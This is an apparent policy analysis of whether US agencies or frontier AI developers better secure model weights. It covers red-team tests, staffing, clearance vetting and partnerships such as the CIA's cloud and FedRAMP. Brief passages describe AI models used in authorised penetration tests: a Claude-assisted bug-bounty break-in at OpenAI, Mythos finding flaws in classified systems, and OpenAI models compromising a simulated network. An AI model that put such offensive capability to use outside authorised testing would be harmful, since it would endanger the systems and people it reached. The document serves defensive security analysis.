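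This was one agency almost four years ago, so the result may not represent the government today. Organisations outside the federal government can also do badly against the same testers. In 2022 CISA's red team broke into a large operator of critical infrastructure that had asked for a test. CISA described the operator's security as mature, but the operator's defenders didn't notice the testers even when the testers tried to provoke a response. Multifactor login did keep the testers out of one sensitive system. CISA did not name this organisation either, and it was probably not a large technology company, so we can learn little about Google from the two exercises.

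The Pentagon has a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of military systems. The GAO reported in 2018 that military testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. In another, the people responsible had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. Some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. These findings are old, but they show that military systems can have basic weaknesses too.

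In its annual report for 2021, the test office complained that the Pentagon was storing highly sensitive data with commercial cloud companies under contracts that didn't let it test their systems independently. The Pentagon therefore couldn't check how good the companies' defences were. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The cut makes the office less able to supply the evidence that a fair comparison needs.

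### Tests at companies

Google has had a red team for more than a decade. In *Hacking Google*, a 2022 film series by the company, team members recalled getting hold of confidential material about Google Glass, its computerised spectacles, before the product came out. In 2023 Google described a related team that attacks its AI systems and considers attacks such as stealing a model. Google said conventional security measures, such as properly restricting access to models, could greatly reduce many of the risks.

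Google deserves some credit for publicising a case in which its defences failed, but it chose which case to publicise, and the film came out years after the product. Google doesn't regularly publish how often its red team succeeds or how long it goes unnoticed. The public doesn't know whether the red team has ever reached the weights of a leading Google model. CISA's report on the civilian agency is much better evidence, because it explains what the defenders missed and why.

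Government agencies and technology companies also invite outsiders to look for flaws. Google paid more than 600 researchers nearly $12 million in 2024 for reporting them. The Pentagon started offering similar rewards in 2016, and in 2020 CISA ordered civilian agencies to set up ways for the public to report flaws. These programmes are useful, but someone with a zero-day worth millions of dollars to a spy agency may not report it for a much smaller reward.

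*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI as part of a bug-hunting programme, so it was closer to a test than a hostile attack. OpenAI was right to encourage such work. According to CBS News, three people broke in with help from an Anthropic model. Entering one of OpenAI's systems is much easier than copying its most valuable weights, and nothing public suggests that the researchers reached the weights.

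### How much a failed attack proves

A test in which the testers break in is fairly easy to interpret, but one in which they fail is only as informative as they are skilled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is an 80% chance its system has a weakness a leading state could exploit. It hires a red team that would find such a weakness 40% of the time, and the team finds nothing.

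There was a 48% chance that the weakness existed and the team missed it (0.80 × 0.60), and a 20% chance that there was nothing to find. The probability that the system has the weakness is now 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 71%, down from 80%, so the clean report should reassure the company only slightly. If a second, equally skilled team also finds nothing, and its chance of success doesn't depend on the first team's result, the probability falls to about 59%.

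Suppose instead that the NSA carries out the first test, and that it would find the weakness 90% of the time. If it finds nothing, the probability that the weakness exists falls from 80% to about 29%. We can therefore learn more from a single test by highly skilled attackers than from several by ordinary ones. This is a good argument for the mock attacks Nevo proposes.

If the NSA kept its most valuable zero-days out of the exercise, its chance of finding the weakness might be closer to 40%, and a clean result would again leave the company at 71%.

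### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

Describing a government test, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses at the hearing, none of them from the NSA. One came from a technology trade association and the others from three policy research organisations, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now. Warner was repeating Rudd's account to support an argument. Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes Warner as saying "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning against relying on voluntary testing when the next company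 might be less ethical.

The Economist repeated Warner's words, and social media users then wrongly claimed on the basis of them that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, thought it a mistake to read the quotation literally. Joshi believed the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and regretted not adding these caveats.

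An unnamed American official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published by WGAU as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together. Mythos found some vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

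A flaw may be impossible to use because another protection blocks the way, or it may give an attacker access to nothing valuable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also points out that the account depends on a single unnamed official, and that nobody has claimed a real intruder compromised any system. In another report, an unnamed official said that Warner had misunderstood Rudd, and that Rudd did talk about hours rather than weeks but was describing a test of internal networks.

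It is also unclear what the agencies tested. Constantin says they ran Mythos against their own classified environments. Virtual Uncle thinks they used replicas, which would be a sensible precaution, but gives no source. Officials haven't publicly said which networks were involved, how many flaws Mythos found or what access the testers had at the start.

The testers' starting access matters most for judging classified networks. If they ran Mythos on a computer already connected to one, as seems likely, they skipped the hardest part of a foreign hacker's job. Their success would then suggest that a dishonest employee, or malware from a supplier, could do a lot of damage, but it would not show that a hacker abroad could get in or get stolen files out.

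Even Warner's version would not show that agencies defend themselves worse than companies do. No large technology company appears to have published results of a similar test on its own internal network, where Mythos might have found just as many flaws. The agencies at least looked for their weaknesses with one of the best tools available. In this case an AI company helped the government, whereas most proposals for protecting weights involve the government helping AI companies.

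The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

Models with this much skill could make companies less dependent on the government for realistic tests. A developer could run its own best model against its defences every day, while Nevo's plan would bring in government testers four times a year. The developer would still need people to fix what the model found. A model that searches a network for software flaws also would not test whether a foreign intelligence service could recruit employees or tamper with equipment. An intelligence agency knows how foreign services do both, and can imitate them in an exercise with the company's consent.

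## Security staff: numbers, pay and vetting

A mock attack by the NSA would help an AI company only if the agency had skilled people to run it and the company had engineers to fix the flaws those people found. Leading companies can pay those engineers about twice as much as most agencies can. Intelligence agencies have more people who know from experience how states attack, and they can vet staff in ways that are illegal for a company.

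### Counting federal staff

GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) has the fullest public count. As of April 2024, 23 civilian agencies reported at least 63,934 employees in cyber jobs, at a cost of $9.3 billion a year. The count includes people who run ordinary IT as well as those who secure it, and leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GAO calls the figures incomplete and unreliable.

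The contractor figures are unreliable. Agencies reported 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion, or about $1.25 million each. They probably know what they spend on contracts but not how many people the contracts provide. GAO found that 22 of the 23 agencies had only partial data on their contractors or none.

GAO asked the White House's cyber office to fix these gaps, but reported that by April 2026 the office had identified no steps to do so. The public also now has less workforce data. On December 1, Heckman reported that the Office of Personnel Management had taken two workforce dashboards offline as a precaution while it reviewed the data behind them (*OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*, 2026).

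There is even less data on departures and vacancies. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) found that civil servants left at about the usual rate between January and August 2026, while hiring ran about a quarter below normal. These are averages across most of the civil service, and professions differ widely, so they are weak evidence about security staff. Agencies also struggle to share their specialists. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026), 634 people applied to a programme that lent cyber staff to other agencies, and eight completed a placement before the government effectively halted it.

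Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of security. Microsoft said in September 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to improving its security, more than half the federal count. Hackers still broke into servers running its SharePoint software around the world in July 2025. A sudden loss of staff is more informative than a total because it can show that an agency has stopped doing work it used to do.

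### The cuts at CISA

Matishak (2026) reported in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses while denying Jan. 6* that CISA had lost a third of its staff since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 people had quit or been fired. In November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported an internal memo's estimate that about 40% of positions in the agency's key areas of work were vacant.

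CISA's leaders want to rebuild, and planned about 300 new hires in 2026. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that most of those recruits were still waiting for security clearances. The administration's 2027 budget proposed removing nearly 900 more posts, about three times the number CISA had planned to fill.

CISA may not get a permanent director soon either. In November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief. A senator from each party plans to delay the vote, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). LoSapio told senators that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security. That is true in general, but he also said he couldn't yet judge the agency's condition from outside.

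Some evidence suggests the cuts have already made CISA less helpful. Greig reports that industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support". This matters for the assistance claim because Nevo's plan would give CISA new work on staff screening and code audits. An agency with a third fewer people would struggle to take this on without dropping other work.

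It is much less clear that the cuts enabled hackers to break into federal systems in November 2026. YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026) notes that no official inquiry has linked the intrusions to staffing changes. Agencies also suffered serious break-ins before 2025, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the cuts were responsible. A better test would compare how quickly CISA responded to requests for help before and after the cuts. Members of Congress have asked GAO to study the effects, but GAO was still deciding in August whether to do so.

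The NSA has also faced disruption. The Record reported in May 2025 that the agency planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs, and according to YAC News it went 11 months without a permanent chief after Trump fired the previous one. An AI company that relied on either agency would have to plan for such changes, which depend more on politics than on the security threat.

### Pay

Most white-collar civil servants are on a pay scale called the General Schedule, which tops out at $197,200 in 2026, even in San Francisco. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, has a separate pay scheme for cyber specialists. When the scheme launched in 2021, the department could pay them up to the vice president's salary, which was $255,800 at the time, and up to $332,100 in limited cases.

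In 2025 Google advertised senior security engineering jobs in the United States at salaries of $166,000 to $244,000, plus a bonus and shares. The table uses the midpoint of that range. Its figures for the bonus and shares are assumptions, chosen to bring total pay close to what engineers at this level report on salary websites.

| | General Schedule ceiling | Special cyber scheme, normal ceiling | Senior security engineer at Google |
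|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $197,200 | $255,800 | $205,000 |
| Bonus | Not counted | Not counted | $31,000 |
| Shares vesting in the year | None | None | $150,000 |
| **Total** | **$197,200** | **$255,800** | **$386,000** |

The Google engineer earns about twice the ordinary federal pay ceiling and one and a half times the special ceiling. The salaries are close, so nearly all of the gap comes from shares. A frontier developer may pay even more. In 2025, Anthropic advertised security engineering jobs at roughly $300,000 to $405,000 before any shares.

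The comparison probably understates the usual gap, because it sets the most that agencies can pay against a fairly typical offer from Google. GAO's figures work out to about $145,000 per federal employee, although the faults in the data affect that average too. However, federal jobs come with a good pension and, until the layoffs of 2025, offered unusual job security. Agencies can also pay retention bonuses, but the department's inspector general found in September 2025 that CISA had given them to many staff whose jobs weren't mainly about cybersecurity.

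Low pay should make it hardest for agencies to hire people who defend networks, because they can do nearly the same work at a company for more money. It should matter less when agencies hire people to break into foreign networks, since hardly any private employer can legally offer that work.

### How a clearance works

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* describes what happens to someone applying for an intelligence job:

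1. The agency makes a conditional job offer. Nobody can start the process without one.
2. The applicant fills in a long form about their life, including past addresses, foreign contacts and debts.
3. Some agencies give a lie detector test, a psychological examination or both.
4. Officials check the applicant's credit and search government records.
5. Investigators confirm past jobs, education and homes, and interview the applicant, friends, neighbours and colleagues.
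6. Officials weigh the results against a published list of concerns, such as foreign influence, money problems and drug use, and decide.

The clearance process takes nine to 12 months on average. An AI company's staff would normally go through the slightly faster version for contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives the current average for a first Top Secret clearance as 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

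Official figures can look much better than this. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives 82 days for high-risk cases in spring 2026, but that covers only the investigation. The figure would have been 67 days under the council's previous method, which counted only the fastest 90% of cases. The data may also be wrong. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers, reports that GAO checked 42 official statistics on clearance times and found 36 of them inaccurate.

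The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most investigations, hopes AI will speed them up. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described AI making many small decisions and then passing them up to a human. The average high-risk investigation still took nearly three months in spring 2026, so any gains had reached only part of the process.

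The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of people start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision. The preliminary check takes about 24 days in high-risk cases. The estimate is based on data from about half of agencies. A preliminary check would be a reasonable basis for giving a new engineer routine work, but a poor one for giving them access to model weights that a foreign state badly wants.

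After granting a clearance, agencies used to reinvestigate the holder every few years. They now search police, financial and other records automatically and follow up on anything worrying, which should catch an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. But the searches produce more alerts than investigators can handle promptly, and the number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. ClearanceJobs reports that some people with unresolved alerts are still working in trusted positions. Record searches also would not have revealed the workplace behaviour that was the main warning sign in the cases of Schulte and Teixeira.

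AI companies also can't simply request a clearance for an employee. The company needs an agency to sponsor it and a reason to handle classified material. Normally, only American citizens can get a clearance. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, and most researchers don't need access to complete weights. But requiring a clearance for everyone near the weights would exclude some of a company's best people.

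### What a company may do instead

Private employers can copy parts of this process. The table shows which parts a company can generally copy in California, where most frontier developers are based.

| Check | Government clearance | Private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal history | A detailed form; lying on it is a crime | Its own form; an applicant who lies usually risks only the job |
| Criminal record | FBI and police records | Commercial checks, only after a job offer |
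| Credit | Full check | Allowed, with consent, for staff who handle trade secrets |
| Lie detector | Some agencies require it | Illegal in hiring for almost all companies |
| Psychological examination | Some agencies require it | Only after an offer, and for everyone entering the same kind of job |
| Foreign ties | Can be a reason to refuse | May ask about conflicts of interest, but may not reject people for their national origin |
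| After hiring | Automatic searches of official records | Monitoring of work accounts and devices |

The ban on lie detectors probably does little harm to companies' security. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the tests weren't accurate enough for screening employees. In its example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. Agencies reply that the test deters spies and prompts confessions, which may be true, but an honest employee could easily lose a job over a false result.

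Companies' lack of access to official records is a bigger handicap. An applicant with a false identity may have convincing references and pass a commercial background check, while an intelligence agency may already know the name or address. Anthropic has had such applicants. An agency could help by checking a short list of names against its files and warning the company of any match. Congress would probably have to set rules for this, since a mistaken warning could end someone's career without their ever learning why.

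Companies have an advantage once an employee has started work, because they own the laptops, accounts and code systems and can record nearly everything the employee does on them. An agency can do the same on its own networks, though the CIA failed to do so on DevLAN.

### Knowledge of how states attack

The most distinctive skills at the NSA, and at counterparts such as Britain's GCHQ and Israel's Unit 8200, come from carrying out attacks. In 2013 Der Spiegel published a leaked NSA catalogue of spying equipment, which included a USB plug with a hidden radio transmitter that could send data out of a computer with no network connection. An engineer who has built such a device knows where to look for one in an AI company's data centre.

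Companies also know a great deal about state attacks. At Google, Mandiant investigates these attacks and Project Zero finds the kind of flaws that spies exploit. But companies mostly learn about operations that someone has caught, while an agency also knows which of its own methods have gone unnoticed for years, and an SL5 system has to withstand those methods.

Agencies also have more people who are skilled at breaking into networks. In 2018 Cyber Command reported that its main force had reached full strength, with 133 teams and about 6,200 people, though many of them defend networks rather than attack them. A frontier developer can hire a few veterans of this work, but it would struggle to assemble several full teams. This is a reason to borrow government testers. It is a weaker argument for having the government guard the model weights, because the NSA has lost its own files despite its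 skill at breaking into other people's systems.

### Hiring from the intelligence agencies

The developers are already recruiting former officials. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. It also set up an advisory council that includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director.

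A former counterintelligence officer can recognise the early stages of a foreign approach, such as a generous consulting offer followed by increasingly specific questions. They can also train staff to report such approaches and run an internal inquiry without alerting the suspect, and they know whom to call at the FBI. Board members and advisers bring contacts and judgement, but they don't review code or watch alerts, so appointing famous ones is weak evidence that a company's daily security has improved.

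People who leave an agency lose access to its secrets, and getting it back requires a new job or contract that calls for it. Suppose a former FBI officer at OpenAI learns that an engineer has been meeting a foreign businessman. The officer can't search the bureau's files for the businessman's name, tap his phone or ask a former colleague to share secret reports. Former officers' knowledge also goes out of date as foreign intelligence services change their methods.

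A company could fill part of this gap by getting clearances for a few security staff and having agencies brief them regularly, as Nevo and Feith both suggest. Former officers would be well suited to these briefings because they know how intelligence reports are written and how often they are wrong.

People also move from companies to government. Trump nominated Palantir's security chief, Michael LoSapio, to lead CISA (DiMolfetta, 2026), and the new director of the clearance agency has worked in commercial cloud computing. Such moves can bring companies' methods into government, but the pay gap makes it easier for engineers to leave agencies than to join them. If AI companies hire many of the NSA's best attackers, the agency will have fewer people to run the mock attacks that those companies need.

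## Systems that government and companies secure together

Amazon built a cloud for the CIA's secret files, Microsoft maintains much of the Pentagon's sensitive computing, and a nuclear weapons laboratory runs an OpenAI model on a classified network. These arrangements are the most direct evidence about the assistance claim, and most divide the work similarly.

| Arrangement | Companies' part | Government's part |
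|---|---|---|
| CIA cloud | Amazon built and runs it | Owns and guards the site, and clears the staff |
| Pentagon's Microsoft cloud | Microsoft builds and maintains it | Decides who may handle the data and reviews Microsoft's security plan |
| FedRAMP | Cloud companies run the services and pay outside assessors | Sets the standard and checks the assessments |
| NSA services for defence contractors | Contractors run their own networks | Pays for filtering and testing, and supplies warnings |
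| Google after the 2009 attack | Google rebuilt its own defences | The NSA reportedly helped analyse the attack |
| OpenAI model at Los Alamos | OpenAI supplied the model | The laboratory runs it on a classified network |

Companies run the system in every case except Los Alamos, while the government sets rules, vets people or supplies warnings. These partnerships can give defenders better engineering or better intelligence about attackers. They can also weaken security, because new people and connections give attackers more ways in.

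### The CIA's cloud

Amazon normally rents out computers in its own buildings, which customers reach over the internet. For the CIA, it agreed in 2013 to run a data centre that the agency would own, so secret files would stay off the public internet. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* puts the contract at $600 million. The system started going live in August 2014 and was open to all 17 American intelligence agencies.

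NSA and CIA officials said the cloud made their agencies safer. Alex Voultepsis, an NSA engineering chief, thought one shared system was more secure than many older ones (Fortune, 2015). Sherrill Nicely, the CIA's chief information officer, said AWS's cloud helped the agency "secure workloads better" (Bushell-Embling, 2016, *CIA CIO calls AWS's cloud a "godsend"*). John Edwards, who also served as the CIA's chief information officer, said he didn't think anything was better protected than the agency's cloud (IBTimes UK, *The CIA's private cloud is 'pretty close' to invincible*).

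These opinions are weak evidence. Voultepsis spoke at a conference that Amazon sponsored, Edwards spoke at an Amazon event, and none of the three officials gave a figure. The CIA has not published how many break-ins it had, or how quickly it installed urgent fixes, before and after the move.

The engineering argument is still good, because Amazon can fix one shared system faster than agencies can repair dozens of old ones. Edwards said that trying out a new program used to take months of purchasing and now took minutes. He described the design as a commercial cloud that the CIA had put behind its own "guards, gates and guns". Amazon supplied most of the engineering and the CIA most of the physical protection, so the partnership used a company's skills to improve the government's systems.

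The new risks are that Amazon's staff need access to the cloud to maintain it, and that many agencies keep their secrets on one system, where a single flaw could affect them all. In 2020 the CIA chose five companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM) for a successor contract. Spreading the work limits the damage from one company's mistake, but it also means more staff to vet and more connections to guard.

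No foreign state is publicly known to have stolen data from the classified cloud, though the CIA might well keep such a theft secret. The cloud also didn't protect anything the agency kept elsewhere. Schulte copied the CIA's hacking tools from DevLAN, a separate network, in April 2016, about 20 months after the cloud began operating.

### Engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud

The Pentagon requires anyone who handles its sensitive cloud data to be an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft, which relies on engineers around the world, got around this rule by using American supervisors called "digital escorts". In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain the Pentagon's cloud under this supervision for nearly a decade.

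When an engineer in China asked to work on a problem, an escort with a security clearance joined a video call and typed or pasted the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. In principle, the engineer never touched the system. But many of the escorts knew little about programming, and one staffing company advertised the job at $18 an hour. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement said an escort would have no idea if someone sent a malicious program with an innocent name such as "fix_servers".

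The data was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft said the foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it also used automated code checks and an internal review of requests. Those checks may have stopped some attacks. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers attacked the Pentagon, although a successful attack could be hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance.

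The government's rules and Microsoft's wish to save money both contributed to the problem. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, told ProPublica that the Pentagon had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly. He said this would have cost too much and escorts were "the path of least resistance". The citizenship rule ensured that the person at the keyboard had the required citizenship status. Federal guidance on maintenance also called for escorts to be technically qualified, but in practice a clearance mattered much more than programming skill.

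The government had several chances to notice. Microsoft's 125-page security plan from February 2025 mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel", but ProPublica found that it never said some of these personnel were foreigners working abroad. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. A former contractor had complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. An inspector general interviewed him, then closed the case and referred it to management.

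Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the arrangement becoming public. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the company a "letter of concern", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code, ProPublica reported. Microsoft had also used its China-based staff on systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments, and suggested it would stop there too. In September the Pentagon banned its suppliers from using staff in China and told them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

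In December, Congress restricted who can do Pentagon IT work, but accounts differ on whom the law bans. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describe a ban on people located in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even when an American supervises them. The difference would matter if Congress copied the rule for AI companies, because a Chinese citizen working as a researcher in San Francisco could keep working on a model under a ban by location but not under a ban by citizenship.

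This partnership added exposure, and no public measure shows whether Microsoft's engineering made up for it. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how its inquiries were going. The new law requires regular briefings to Congress on security incidents and how well the controls work. Better evidence may therefore exist by now, but the public may not see it.

### Certifying cloud services

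Before 2011, each federal agency checked cloud services for itself. The White House then created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that one thorough review could serve every agency. A cloud company pays an approved firm to assess its service. An agency that wants the service reviews the assessment, and FedRAMP checks the whole package before approving the service.

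GAO's *Federal Authorization Program Usage Increasing, but Challenges Need to Be Fully Addressed* (2024) found that 24 large agencies increased their FedRAMP authorisations by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. This figure doesn't measure how often hackers break into the approved services. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 stole officials' email from a Microsoft service that FedRAMP had approved.

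ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a FedRAMP review, that of GCC High, a group of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. In 2020 the reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the services encrypt data as it moves between servers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Microsoft supplied papers about its encryption, but the reviewers still couldn't tell where the data was protected. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions.

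A new team tried again to review GCC High in 2024 and got through only two of its many services. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft looked for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High that December, with conditions, largely because several agencies already depended on it.

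Microsoft blamed FedRAMP for not setting a standard for the diagrams, and said it had provided comprehensive documents and met the conditions of approval. Justice Department officials thought the service was an improvement on old government data centres. They may have been right, since the reviewers' inability to confirm that the service was secure didn't show that it was less secure than what it replaced. The Energy Department's experience in July 2025 gives the officials' view some support, because the SharePoint attackers couldn't use the same flaws against Microsoft's cloud.

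The review produced some engineering benefit. One reviewer told Justice officials that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside part of the system. This is a good reason to have skilled government reviewers with the power to insist on answers. FedRAMP lost most of that power because agencies could use the product during the review, which made a refusal very disruptive.

Critics also object that companies pay their own assessors. A former reviewer said that two firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says the payments create no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet its standards. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any criticism they were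 unwilling to put in their reports, which suggests it knew the official reports could understate problems.

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget. Its parent agency says the programme's job is to give agencies enough information to judge a cloud service's risk, not to decide whether the service is secure enough. But GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) found that four agencies fully monitored only three of eight cloud systems and did not always review the security reports that cloud companies sent them.

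FedRAMP 20x, a reform that agencies are due to switch to by September 2027, aims to have cloud companies produce security data that software can check automatically. These checks could catch problems that nobody currently reads about. They would be less useful if a company measured the wrong things or left out information, as Microsoft did about its engineers in China.

### Weapons data and the NSA's help for contractors

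Defence contractors are probably the closest parallel to frontier developers. They are private companies with files that foreign states badly want, and they keep many of these files on internet-connected networks.

States have stolen a lot of data from defense contractors. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter jet, although Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, disputed that they had obtained anything classified. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to helping hackers in China steal military aircraft data from American companies, including Boeing. In early 2018, according to The Washington Post, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched supersonic missile. The contractor had kept this highly sensitive material on an unclassified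 network.

Contractors worked under government security rules and employed people with clearances, so these thefts are evidence that rules and vetting aren't enough. For years, the Pentagon mostly let contractors vouch for their own compliance. It started phasing in certification by outside assessors in November 2025.

The NSA began offering more practical help in 2020 through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. One free service filters the lookups a computer makes before it connects to a website. If an employee clicks a link to a site on a list of dangerous addresses, the filter stops the connection. The list combines commercial information with the NSA's own, according to NSA (2024). One small manufacturer said it took 15 minutes to connect to the service.

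In return, the NSA receives the lookup data, which it can search for signs of foreign hackers. An NSA official told ClearanceJobs that the agency rightly lacks a view of domestic networks. The filter gives it part of that view, with the companies' agreement. This is the clearest example of a partnership that improves intelligence for both sides.

It is unclear how much the NSA's secret intelligence adds. A pilot examined more than four billion lookups and blocked more than 13 million, or about 0.3%, Security Magazine reports. Those figures don't separate threats that only the NSA knew about from those on lists that any company can buy. They also don't show how many thefts the pilot prevented, because one infected computer may try to reach the same address thousands of times.

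The NSA also pays for automated tests that try to break into contractors' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA's Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) reports that the tests found 50,000 flaws at 200 companies, and that the companies dealt with about 70% of them. At one company, the testing software took five minutes to reach more than three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers.

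That 70% is the best before-and-after figure for any of these partnerships, but it counts flaws, not break-ins. The companies had an average of 250 flaws each before the tests and 75 after the repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each flaw gives an attacker an independent 1% chance of getting in. The chance of a break-in would then fall by less than half, from about 92% to 53%, because the attacker needs only one flaw that works. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first would reduce the risk much more, and the NSA helps contractors decide which repairs are most urgent.

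Horizon3.ai, a commercial security company, supplies the testing software, so a developer with money could buy similar tests without the NSA. The agency mainly helped by paying for the tests and persuading small companies to take part. This help is very useful to a manufacturer with 20 employees but much less useful to Google or OpenAI.

The services also add some exposure. The lookup data shows which sites a company's computers contact, and a list of the company's unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief. But neither service requires the NSA to hold the designs a contractor is trying to protect, so the exposure is much smaller than if the agency kept copies.

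Few contractors get this help. The testing programme planned to reach 1,000 of the industry's roughly 300,000 companies in 2025. A separate Pentagon programme for sharing warnings stopped admitting contractors for a time but was recruiting again in May 2026 (Host (2026), in *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

No published figures compare break-ins at contractors that use the NSA's services with break-ins at those that don't. Even if contractors using the services had fewer break-ins, the reason could be that more careful companies sign up. The NSA could test whether the services help by offering them to half of a group of similar contractors and comparing the two halves after a year, before including the rest.

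A frontier AI developer could probably sign up for NSA's services, which are open to any company with a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025.

### Google and the NSA

Google's reported work with the NSA after the 2009 attack would be an especially useful case, because Google had strong engineers of its own. According to The Washington Post's sources, the NSA would not see users' searches or emails, and Google would not share proprietary data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for records of the work, but in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld the NSA's refusal to say whether it had any.

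In 2012, Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, invited Google's Eric Schmidt to a classified briefing on threats to mobile devices, according to emails that Al Jazeera America published in 2014. Schmidt replied that he couldn't attend on the proposed date. The emails are evidence that the agency offered Google intelligence, but they don't show whether Google became safer as a result.

Google's security improved a great deal after 2009, but the publicly known improvements, such as BeyondCorp, were Google's own engineering. The NSA may have told Google something important about the attackers. Without the records, we can't reliably tell how much each contributed, so Google's later success isn't evidence for partnership.

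### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory moved the machine to a classified network. By August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and its parent agency, NNSA (2025).

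Questions asked on a classified network can't go to OpenAI's data centres, so the Los Alamos computer that runs the company's model must hold a copy of the weights. This makes Los Alamos the best available test of government custody of a company's model, although OpenAI kept its own copies.

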